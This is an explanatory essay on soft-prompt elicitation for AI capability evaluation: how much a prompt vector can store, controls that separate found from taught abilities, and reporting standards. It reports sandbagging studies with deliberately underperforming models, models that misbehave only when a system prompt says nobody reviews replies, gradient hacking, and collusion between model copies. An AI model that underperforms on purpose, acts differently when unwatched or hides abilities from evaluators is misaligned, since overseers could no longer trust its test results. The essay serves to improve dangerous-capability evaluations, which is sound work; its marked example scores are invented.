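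Rare abilities are easy to miss. If a model learns a rule that saves one bit on each question where it applies, but it applies to only 1% of the test questions, the expected improvement is 0.01 bits per question. An evaluator looking for an unusual but dangerous ability should therefore test mainly on questions that need it. Better prediction also doesn't always mean better performance. After training, the smaller Qwen2.5 models predicted held-out reasoning text better, but their reasoning scores rose only slightly or fell.

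The EDL formula doesn't require the trained parameters to be weights, so an evaluator could also calculate EDL for a soft prompt. Nordby's training runs never finished a full pass through the data, so each recorded training loss already comes from examples that the prompt had not seen. Adding up those losses and subtracting the final test loss would show how many bits each prompt took from its training data. Unlike the vector count, this measure would distinguish a one-vector prompt that needed a few examples from one that needed thousands.

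## Telling whether an ability was found or taught

Suppose a model scores 30% on a set of chemistry questions, and a soft prompt trained on 640 other chemistry questions raises the score to 60%. The training may have found knowledge already in the model's weights. But it may also have put some chemistry into the prompt, because gradient descent fitted the vectors to correct answers. Excess description length roughly measures how much the training data contributed, but it doesn't show whether they contributed a description of the task or the chemistry itself. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator needs to know how much information a prompt can hold, and needs control runs in which one of the explanations can't apply.

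### How much a prompt can hold

A soft prompt of ten vectors, each containing 4,096 16-bit numbers, takes up 512 times as many bits as the 1,280 needed to store the answers to 640 four-option questions. So even a prompt that is tiny compared with the model can be large enough to store the answers.

A model can't make use of every bit in a vector, however. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much it can use. They trained a single input vector to make a frozen model reproduce one particular text, then started again with a new vector for the next text. In theory, a vector can specify at most this many tokens:

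(numbers in the vector × bits per number) / log₂(vocabulary size)

For a vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the limit is 1,931 tokens. The table shows how much text Kuratov and colleagues stored in one vector. They counted a text as stored if the model predicted over 99% of its tokens correctly, given the correct tokens before each one.

| Model | Longest book extract | Longest string of random words | Information stored, random words |
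|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 96 tokens | 72 tokens | 630 bits |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 tokens | 316 tokens | 2,265 bits |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 tokens | 460 tokens | 3,383 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 tokens | 792 tokens | 4,541 bits |

The random words are the better test, because knowing English barely helps a model predict them, so the vector has to supply nearly all the information. The books may have been in the models' training data, but the results were almost the same for fan fiction published after the models' release. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes a similar procedure that trains the embedding of one new token until a frozen model generates a chosen text exactly.

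In all three Llama models, a vector stores about 1.1 bits per number. Weights hold more, with *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reporting 3.5 to 4 bits per weight for GPT-style models and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reporting 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained number for LoRA on a small model. Even so, one vector in Llama-3.1-8B holds about three and a half times as much information as the answers to 640 four-option questions. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens with 16 vectors, 14 times as many as with one.

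Ordinary training probably stores much less in a soft prompt than the prompt can hold. Nordby's single vector for Pythia-410M jumbled a phrase of nine tokens, but Kuratov and colleagues stored 72 random tokens in one vector for the same model. Nordby's vector had a harder job, since it had to interrupt other texts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that training left most of the vector's capacity unused.

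Answering questions is also harder than reciting a text, because the model has to match each question with its own answer. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* proves a limit for this case. If the prompt has n vectors and each answer has m tokens, the number of arbitrary question-and-answer pairs that a given transformer can reliably learn from the prompt is at most:

C × n/m

C depends on the transformer and on how precise the outputs must be. Doubling the prompt's length therefore at most doubles the limit.

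The proof counts how many prompts can differ in their effect. That number is limited because a transformer turns nearly identical prompts into nearly identical outputs. If there were 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such prompts, they could produce at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different sets of answers, which is enough to cover every possible set of answers to 500 four-option questions, but not to 501. A second theorem shows that every transformer also has a limit that no prompt can exceed, however long it is. Roughly speaking, only the mixture of vectors matters in a very long prompt, and only a limited number of mixtures differ in their effect.

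These theorems don't give a useful number for a real model. C depends on how sharply the output can change when the input changes, and the known bounds on this are very loose. The theorems also apply to arbitrary answers, whereas real answers follow patterns that take far fewer bits to store. An evaluator should therefore assume that a prompt of ordinary length can hold whatever can be learned from the training set.

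### Facts that the training data gives away

Testing on new questions rules out memorized answers, but not patterns that the training and test questions share.

These patterns are easy to underestimate. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found that facts such as people's birthplaces are partly predictable from one another, even though learning that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born. They used the same 41 relations as Qin and Eisner and trained a soft prompt for each on 800 facts that were not in the test. With these prompts, BERT-base filled in 48.6% of the test facts correctly, compared with 42.2% with AutoPrompt's searched words and 31.1% with handwritten prompts.

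Zhong and colleagues then tried to predict the same test facts without a language model. Always giving the most common answer in the training data was right 17.3% of the time. A simple classifier that also looked at the words in the subject's name was right 24.6% of the time. It reached 62% on manufacturers, because a product's name can include its maker's name, as in "Chevrolet Impala" and "BMW M Coupe". For the relation between places and continents, 72% of the answers were "Antarctica".

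Zhong and colleagues tested which facts could be predicted from the training data alone. They used this classifier and two versions of BERT whose weights they had partly or wholly randomized before fine-tuning. They called a fact easy if any of the three predicted it, and hard otherwise.

| Prompt | 10,546 easy facts | 23,493 hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
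| Soft prompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt beat the handwritten prompts by 26.7 points on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones, so its overall gain is weak evidence of what BERT knew. The soft prompts beat them by 34.1 points on easy facts and 8.7 on hard ones, and the gain on hard facts is good evidence that they also brought out knowledge the handwritten prompts had missed. The split between easy and hard facts is only approximate, though, because a better classifier might predict some of the hard facts, and BERT may really know many of the easy ones.

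A taught pattern is sometimes easier to see in a model's mistakes than in its scores. For Snowdon's location, BERT predicted "Wales" with the handwritten prompt and "Antarctica" with the soft prompt. Text prompts chosen with training data can have the same problem. Adding "a" to the end of "has the position of" made BERT predict "bishop" for 50.9% of people instead of 9.5%, when "bishop" was correct for 27.3%.

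### The random-weights control

In a random-weights control, the evaluator copies the model, replaces the copy's weights with random numbers, and trains the same kind of prompt on it with the same examples. The copy has learned nothing, so any success must come from the prompt, the training examples and the model's architecture.

Zhong and colleagues ran this control on a slightly smaller test set. Soft prompts scored 50.8% with the pretrained BERT and 19.9% with the random copy, which got most of its correct answers by producing the most common answer for each relation. BERT may also know some of the facts that the random copy guessed, so the 30.9-point difference does not show that BERT knows 30.9% of the facts.

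*Probing via Prompting* applies the control to GPT-2 on five language tasks. The researchers trained prefixes of 20 or 200 positions on examples from a set of 116,000. In a sixth task, they gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag and trained the prefix to predict that tag.

| Task | Pretrained GPT-2 | Random GPT-2 | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.3% | 13.1% | 12.6% |
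| Type of phrase | 86.7% | 36.0% | 35.7% |
| Type of name (person, date and so on) | 93.8% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Role of a phrase in the sentence | 85.5% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 90.5% | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| Random tag for each word | 74.5% | 7.7% | 6.6% |

The low scores in the random column show that the prefix and the data could not have produced 94.3% on parts of speech by themselves, so something GPT-2 learned in pretraining was necessary. A small classifier trained on the random model's internal activity scored 47.9% on parts of speech, much better than the prefix did, so it was better able to learn the task without GPT-2's pretraining.

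A low control score doesn't prove that the model already had an ability, as the random tags show. The researchers made up the tags, so GPT-2 can't have learned them in pretraining. The prefix must have learned them from its examples, and it reached 74.5%. Yet the random copy scored only 7.7%, which would normally suggest that the prefix had taught almost nothing. Pretraining had evidently given GPT-2 something the prefix could build on, such as a good way to tell words apart. A model can therefore need its pretraining for a task without having had the ability beforehand.

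This result seems to conflict with Petrov and colleagues' translation test, in which a prefix taught a model almost no Spanish. The random tags were much easier to learn because there were only 48 of them and common words came up repeatedly. The prefix was also three times as long, and GPT-2 is a deeper model.

A random copy may also do badly for technical reasons. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, an adapter on a random model stored 0.71 bits per trained number because the model's outputs were on the wrong scale. When training could also adjust a number that scaled the model's output scores, this rose to 3.23 bits, more than on a pretrained model. Soft prompts may not respond the same way, but an evaluator can easily add the extra number to the control.

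Resetting only the embedding table is also a useful control. For the relation between organizations and the bodies they belong to, Zhong and colleagues' soft prompts scored 2.2% with a fully random BERT and 45.8% when only the embeddings were random. Using the full reset alone would therefore have hidden most of what the prompts could learn from the data. With the pretrained BERT, the handwritten prompt scored 67.1%, slightly above the trained soft prompt's 64.0%, so BERT did have the knowledge and training the prompt had not improved access to it.

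A high control score is easier to interpret because it shows that pretraining was not necessary for that level of performance. For example, Genewein and colleagues' soft prompts made an untrained transformer predict coin tosses well.

### Other controls

The most direct control is to teach the answer format without giving any correct answers. For four-option questions, an evaluator can train the prompt with the loss:

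−log [p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D)]

This loss rewards the model for answering with any of the four letters, regardless of which is right. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.02 and the other letters 0.01 each. If training multiplies all four by 19, the loss falls from 3.0 to 0.05 and A is still the favorite. Any improvement in accuracy then comes from knowledge that the model already had but did not express as a letter. Erkan and colleagues found that knowledge accuracy stayed flat during their training, but their examples contained the correct answers, so this loss would have made a stricter test. However, a prompt can also satisfy this loss by making the model answer "A" every time, so low accuracy may mean that the prompt overrode the model's knowledge.

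In a similar test with shuffled labels, the evaluator mixes up the answers to the training questions, trains the prompt on them, and tests it against the true answers. If accuracy still rises, the correct answers weren't necessary for the improvement. If it doesn't rise, the result is hard to interpret, because the best way to fit shuffled answers is to ignore the question. Random tags instead measure how much the prompt can teach. The evaluator invents a consistent rule and tests whether the model has learned it.

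Testing a prompt on held-out facts rules out memorized answers, and keeping all the test answers out of the training set also rules out a preference for common answers. In Qin and Eisner's version of this test, the gain on BERT-base shrank to about four points. Testing on held-out task types rules out more. If a prompt trained on history and law raises the score on chemistry, it can't have learned the chemistry from its examples, though it may have learned a general habit such as working in steps. If the score doesn't rise, the prompt may be too specific to history and law.

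Testing on longer inputs than those used in training can also show that the prompt taught the model a procedure, as it did with the untrained coin predictor. An evaluator could use longer passages, or questions with eight options instead of four. But an ability the model already had may also weaken on longer inputs if the prompt loses its influence.

Training prompts of several lengths is the weakest of these controls. If one vector does as well as 64, the task probably doesn't need much information, but a single vector in a large model can still hold thousands of bits. A score that keeps rising with length could come from teaching or from a more precise description of the task. Long prompts also need more data. For text prompts, Yu and colleagues prove that the number of examples must grow roughly in proportion to the prompt's length for success on those examples to carry over reliably to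 new ones.

Another check is to put the soft prompt into words, as *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) does for models that find objects in images. With the soft prompt in place, the model describes the objects it is detecting. The researchers turn these descriptions into an ordinary instruction and test the original model with that instruction alone. They repeat the procedure with descriptions written without the soft prompt, and the difference between the two scores measures what the soft prompt added. If a short instruction works as well as the soft prompt, the evaluator can read it and see whether it contains any answers. If it works less well, the missing part may be taught knowledge or just something hard to put into words.

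### A worked design

Suppose an evaluator uses four-option questions on 40 topics to measure a base model's knowledge of organic chemistry. The scores below are invented.

1. Choose 20 topics for training and take 640 questions from them. For the test, use 1,000 new questions on these topics and 1,000 on the other 20.
2. Test the model with a plain text prompt.
3. Train a simple word-based classifier on the 640 questions, without a language model.
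4. Train ten vectors to produce any of the four letters. Stop when nearly all responses are single letters, and don't use accuracy to decide when to stop, since that would let the correct answers back in.
5. Train ten new vectors on the correct answers.
6. Repeat step 5 on a copy of the model with random weights and an adjustable output scale.
7. Give each training topic a random letter, train ten vectors to answer every question with its topic's letter, and score the responses against those letters.

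The evaluator trains each prompt with five seeds and averages the scores.

| Run (invented scores) | Topics used in training | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | 27% | 26% |
| Word-based classifier | 33% | 25% |
| Soft prompt, any letter | 58% | 57% |
| Soft prompt, correct answers | 67% | 59% |
| Soft prompt, correct answers, random weights | 29% | 25% |
| Soft prompt, random letter for each topic | 80% | Not applicable |

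On the training topics, a prompt trained without any correct answers raises the score by 31 points. The model must already have had the knowledge behind that gain, and the text prompt failed to bring it out.

The correct answers add another nine points on the training topics but only two on the new ones. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the two-point gain could easily be chance. The nine-point gain probably isn't, and teaching is a likely explanation. The classifier shows that the training topics contain patterns that help with new questions on the same topics. The 80% in the last row shows that ten vectors can teach the real model a rule about topics that it could not have known, so the 29% with random weights doesn't rule out teaching. The evaluator should report 58% as ability that was already there and the other nine points as possibly taught.

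If instead the any-letter prompt scored 29%, and the prompt trained on correct answers scored 67% on the training topics and 30% on new topics, most of the improvement would probably be taught.

The hardest case to judge is one where the any-letter score is 29%, but a prompt trained on correct answers scores 67% on the training topics and 66% on new ones. The prompt needed the answers, but it also helped with topics outside its examples. The evaluator could then repeat the training with only 20 questions. Their answers contain at most 40 bits of information, which is enough to point to an existing ability but almost certainly too little to teach organic chemistry. If the score on new topics stays near 66%, the model very probably had the knowledge already.

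## What a successful or failed search shows about a model

Even when controls show that a model already had an ability, they don't show who could use it or whether it would ever appear in practice. Suppose a soft prompt raises a coding model's score at finding security flaws from 20% to 70%. An evaluator might want to claim that:

- the frozen model can find the flaws, given some input
- a person who can only type could get the model to find them
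- the model would find them in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to bring out the ability.

### What a success supports

The 70% result directly supports only the first claim. The weights didn't change, so at least one input makes this model find flaws in programs outside the training set, even if the vectors supply part of the skill.

An evaluator who claims that a typed prompt can elicit an ability needs a text prompt that does so. Kongsomjit and colleagues translated their soft prompts into text, and the translations kept only about a third of the soft prompts' performance, so an evaluator can't assume that a soft prompt has an equally good version in words.

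How often a behavior occurs in ordinary use depends on what people send to the model. Nordby argues that a behavior is unlikely to happen by chance if it takes many vectors to produce. That seems reasonable, but a behavior that takes only one vector isn't necessarily common, because no user's text contains that vector.

Ordinary use can also include triggers that no evaluator thought of. Kane and colleagues trained small models to misbehave only when the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, indicated that nobody would review the replies. Under such a prompt, one of the models stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten kinds of text attack, with 100 responses to each, did not distinguish the models from harmless controls. Yet a company that wrote such a system prompt would get this behavior all the time. To find out what a model does in ordinary use, an evaluator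 has to test it on realistic samples of that use.

A conclusive failure would show more than a success does. If a model does something in response to ordinary text, a person could get the same behavior by typing that text, and every text is also a possible sequence of vectors. Proof that no sequence of vectors produces the behavior would therefore rule out all three claims. Nordby draws the practical conclusion that if large soft prompts can't make a model behave badly, users of a chat interface will find it very hard to do so. How far an evaluator can rely on this conclusion depends on how good the search is.

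### Nordby's argument about hiding

Nordby claims that a model trained by gradient descent can't hide features from soft prompts. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Gradient descent built the model's abilities, so gradients must have passed through the parts of the model that produce them.
2. Soft-prompt training sends gradients back through the same parts.
3. The optimizer can therefore find and use whatever those parts do.
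4. If some input can bring out an ability, a soft-prompt search can find such an input.

The second step is true, but the third doesn't follow from it. Gradients depend on the input as well as on the model. Suppose part of a model computes:

y = w × max(0, x − 5) + b

Here x is a number that comes from the input, w and b are weights, and a high y means that the model uses the ability. During pretraining, some texts made x equal to 6, so gradient updates changed w. If an evaluator's search starts where x is 0, the gradient for x is zero, so the optimizer won't increase x to 6, even though that would help. The gradient for b is still 1, so fine-tuning could change y from the same starting point.

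A real model has many paths from input to output, and its gradients are rarely exactly zero. But they can be small or point in an unhelpful direction.

An optimizer can also stall even when a good prompt exists. In Nordby's repetition task, with 16 vectors, the largest model had a higher loss on a five-token phrase (1.40) than on the nine-token phrase that contained it (0.557). The short phrase should have been easier, and Nordby attributes the result to unstable training.

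Repeating the search reduces the chance of missing a working prompt. If each run has a 30% chance of finding one, ten independent runs will all fail about 3% of the time. But runs that share a bad learning rate or poor examples aren't independent, and the chance of success per run is unknown for a real model. Nordby says that a strong attempt would need more tuning of the settings and several prompts per task, which he lacked the resources for.

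The first step also has exceptions. Redwood Research describes a model that gets better at a job as it works by updating an internal state. Its developer might train it on jobs that last days and find that it also learns well over a month. Training never passed gradients through a month of work, and training over such long periods may not converge, so the developer has no reason to expect gradient descent to find the ability again.

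The fourth step covers only abilities that some input can bring out. A short prefix can't replace the attention rules inside a layer, so it may be unable to bring out an ability that appears only after weight tuning. A long document might also bring out an ability that a prefix of ten vectors can't.

Nordby is more cautious in his post than in his paper. He calls hiding difficult rather than impossible, and adds in a footnote that failure is "not a hard guarantee" that the ability is inaccessible. He thinks a model could hide an ability on purpose only through something like gradient hacking, in which it interferes with its own training. Redwood Research also worries more about "boring failures", such as too few examples, than about deliberate hiding. The argument is therefore a good reason to prefer gradients to guesswork, and a fairly good reason to doubt that a model could deliberately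 defeat the search, but it doesn't justify treating one failed search as proof that the ability is inaccessible.

### When elicitation bounds risk

Redwood Research proposes getting an upper bound on risk by measuring a stand-in that is at least as dangerous as the unknown threat.

If the threat is a person, a red team stands in for the attacker. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors representing lone terrorists. The bound holds if the contractors have more labor and skill than the people they represent, and only while conditions stay the same, because better methods may appear. A developer that keeps its weights secure can repeat the evaluation periodically, but no red team can represent everyone who might work on a published model for years.

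If the threat is that the model itself will do worse in the evaluation than in use, the stand-in is a version of the model that tries its best. Redwood Research describes two ways to get one. The first is to prompt a helpful-only model, on the grounds that its training probably removed any reluctance that shows up across many tasks. This can miss a model that underperforms only on a few important ones. The second is to train for the particular ability, by fine-tuning or with a soft prompt. For such training to give a bound, three things must be true:

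- If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
- Underperforming in training gives a higher loss or a lower reward.
- Training then removes the underperformance, on the test tasks as well as the training tasks.

The last condition means something different for a soft prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights. Fine-tuning could remove a habit such as reasoning "I'm being evaluated, so I should do badly", but a soft prompt has to provide an input that doesn't trigger it. This may not be hard, since Redwood Research suggests that training could work by suppressing the signs of an evaluation and imitating the signs of real use. Those signs reach the model through its input, so input vectors are a natural way to imitate them.

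### Tasks that nobody can test directly

An evaluator can't ask a model to attack a real power station, so they have to rely on safer tasks. Redwood Research gives a hypothetical example of ten dangerous tasks, split at random into five for training and five for testing. Collusion, in which copies of a model secretly cooperate, ends up in the test half, and the model does badly at it. The model may be bad at collusion, or it may be underperforming on collusion alone, in which case the training tasks contained no underperformance for the optimizer to correct. Random splitting solves this problem only when there are many tasks.

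A model could underperform on a harmful task, such as collusion, while doing well on the training tasks. Training on collusion itself would avoid this problem but might teach the model to collude. Training on less similar tasks can teach less of the harmful behavior, but it makes it easier for the model to underperform on the harmful task alone.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this with models whose hidden abilities they knew. One team made five models, and another tried to work out which were underperforming. One model, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks. Fine-tuning it on one correct science answer also raised its score on hacking challenges by 17 points. Another, Oak, underperformed only on the hacking challenges. Fine-tuning it on a reasoning problem raised its reasoning score by seven points but did not improve its hacking score, and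 the second team wrongly judged Oak harmless.

A higher score after training does not prove that a model was holding back. Harmless models sometimes improved too, one of them by ten points on science questions. Training can also raise a score by more than the model was hiding. Training on one solved hacking challenge would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, but the password that unlocked Oak raised it by only 13.

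These experiments used fine-tuning, but a soft prompt trained on the wrong tasks would have the same problem. To apply a result to a task that can't be tested, the evaluator needs a reason to think the model would treat that task like the training tasks. Including training tasks similar to the harmful one, such as attacks on a simulated power station, helps. An evaluator can also plant selective underperformance like Oak's in a copy of the model, leave the affected task out of training, and see whether the search still recovers the model's ability on that task.

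The source of the training text matters too. If a model can distinguish human demonstrations from its own text, it may imitate them well during training and still underperform when it generates its own answers. Redwood Research suggests mixing human and model text at irregular intervals so that the model can't predict which comes next.

These stress tests leave some uncertainty. Every model in them underperforms because researchers designed it to, and the tests cover only abilities that researchers can already bring out another way, since otherwise they couldn't tell whether the search had worked. Redwood Research thinks that success with several different kinds of planted underperformance would do much to address the first problem, but the second has no obvious solution.

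### Four patterns of scores

The scores below are invented, for a task where the model finds the faulty line in a short program. The soft prompt and the LoRA are trained on the same examples, where the answer is a line number. In the new format, the programs have a different layout and the model has to describe the fault in a sentence.

| Pattern | Text prompt | Soft prompt | LoRA | Soft prompt, new format |
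|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt and LoRA both high | 20% | 70% | 74% | 66% |
| Only LoRA high | 20% | 24% | 72% | 22% |
| All low | 20% | 22% | 23% | 21% |
| Soft prompt high only in the trained format | 20% | 68% | 70% | 23% |

When the soft prompt and LoRA both score far above the text prompt, the text prompt clearly failed to elicit something the frozen model can do. Their similar scores don't rule out teaching, since both were trained on the same examples. The evaluator should run the controls for teaching and then search harder for a text prompt, because the text prompt's score of 20% may greatly understate what users can get from the model.

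If only LoRA scores high, either it added something to the model or the soft-prompt search failed. To help tell which, the evaluator can test the search on a planted ability, and can also use the LoRA-tuned model as a teacher, training longer soft prompts to match its probabilities for every token. These probabilities give the optimizer much more information than a line number does. If the prompts still fail, it becomes more likely that LoRA made a change that no short input can make. For a model with published weights, the 72% counts as a risk either way.

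Low scores everywhere are evidence that the ability is missing, but their strength depends on how often the searches succeed when an ability is there. Let p be the evaluator's initial probability that the model has the ability, and d the chance that the searches would have found it. After a failure, the probability is:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + 1 − p]

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has an ability, and a search would find the ability 80% of the time if the model had it. A failed search then lowers the chance that the model has the ability to about 8%. If the search would find it only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 26% after a failure. Researchers can roughly estimate this detection rate by running the search on models in which they have planted an ability. Trying both soft prompts and prefix tuning adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same bad examples can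 make both fail.

A soft prompt that works only in the trained format may have learned a shortcut. For example, if the faulty line was usually near the end of the program, the prompt may have learned to favor lines there. Taylor and colleagues saw an extreme case in tic-tac-toe, where one demonstration brought most models close to a perfect score. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the moves it had seen. Alternatively, the model may really be able to find flaws, but the prompt's vectors may draw out that ability only in the trained layout. Training a new prompt on several formats and testing it on another would help distinguish these explanations. Until then, the evaluator should report the 68% as a result for one format.

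### What to report

No agreed standard says how much searching is enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes roughly the effort that a motivated bad actor would make, but concedes that some further improvement is always possible and that the right amount is an open question. Readers therefore need enough detail to judge the effort for themselves:

- Length: every number of vectors tried, with the score for each.
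- Starting vectors: random numbers, ordinary words or possible answers.
- Seeds: how many runs the evaluator made with each setting, and the spread of their scores as well as the best.
- Training data: the source and number of examples, how they differ from the test, and which data the evaluator used to choose settings. Niyigaba and colleagues set aside 400 questions for training and tuning, and chose the settings for every method on those alone.
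- Compute: steps, learning rates and total computing time, including failed runs. Kane and colleagues report about 541 GPU-hours.
- Controls: the best text prompt and how the evaluator found it, weight tuning on the same examples, and tests for teaching. Kane and colleagues also compare each model with similar models that lack the behavior, and each behavior with unrelated ones.
- A known hidden ability: how much of it the same search recovered, and how the evaluator hid it.

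A report of a failed search might then read:

> We trained soft prompts of 10, 30 and 100 vectors on 640 programs, at three learning rates and with five seeds each (45 runs, 60 GPU-hours). We initialized every prompt from the embeddings of common words. The prompt that did best on separate validation programs scored 22% on 1,000 new programs. The best of 200 text prompts scored 20%, and LoRA scored 23%. In a copy of the model with a similar ability locked behind a password, the same search recovered 85% of the hidden performance. We did not test longer prompts or programs of more than 100 lines.

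The figures are invented, but a statement like this could help a reader judge how much the failure means. A report that said only "We tried soft prompts and found nothing" would be almost useless. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists proper elicitation, consistent protocols, and suitable controls and baselines among the things that make an assessment valid. Britain's AI Security Institute has called for shared elicitation practices and published a checklist. None of this guidance is specific to soft prompts.

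### Use by developers and institutes

No developer or government institute seems to have publicly reported using soft prompts to test for dangerous abilities in 2025 or 2026. The best summary of developers' methods is the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight companies. Its November edition lists these methods:

| Developer and model | Reported elicitation methods |
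|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Extra computation, scaffolding (software that organizes the model's work), revised prompts, tools, helpful-only versions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Repeated attempts, tools, custom post-training, scaffolding, prompts |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Repeated attempts, scaffolding, tools, prompts |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | None mentioned |

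OpenAI's "custom post-training" includes helpful-only versions, and the company didn't specify which evaluations used it. The term could cover soft prompts, but nothing in the summary suggests that it does. In the July edition, the Future of Life Institute noted that two developers had tested helpful-only models, but it found no mention of fine-tuning for particular tasks. If developers rarely report even this kind of fine-tuning, it isn't surprising that they don't mention soft prompts. Companies may also use methods that they don't publish.

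The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the abilities of likely attackers. Its examples include fine-tuning and prompt engineering but not soft prompts. Taylor and colleagues, who include researchers from the AI Security Institute and Anthropic, don't list soft prompts among the methods in their auditing game. They used prompts, fine-tuning and several ways of examining a model's internal activity.

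The one clear case of a developer using soft prompts in evaluation is Erkan's work on answer formats, published through Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. That work concerns ordinary benchmarks, but for eliciting hidden abilities, Niyigaba and colleagues call fine-tuning on correct demonstrations the most widely adopted method.
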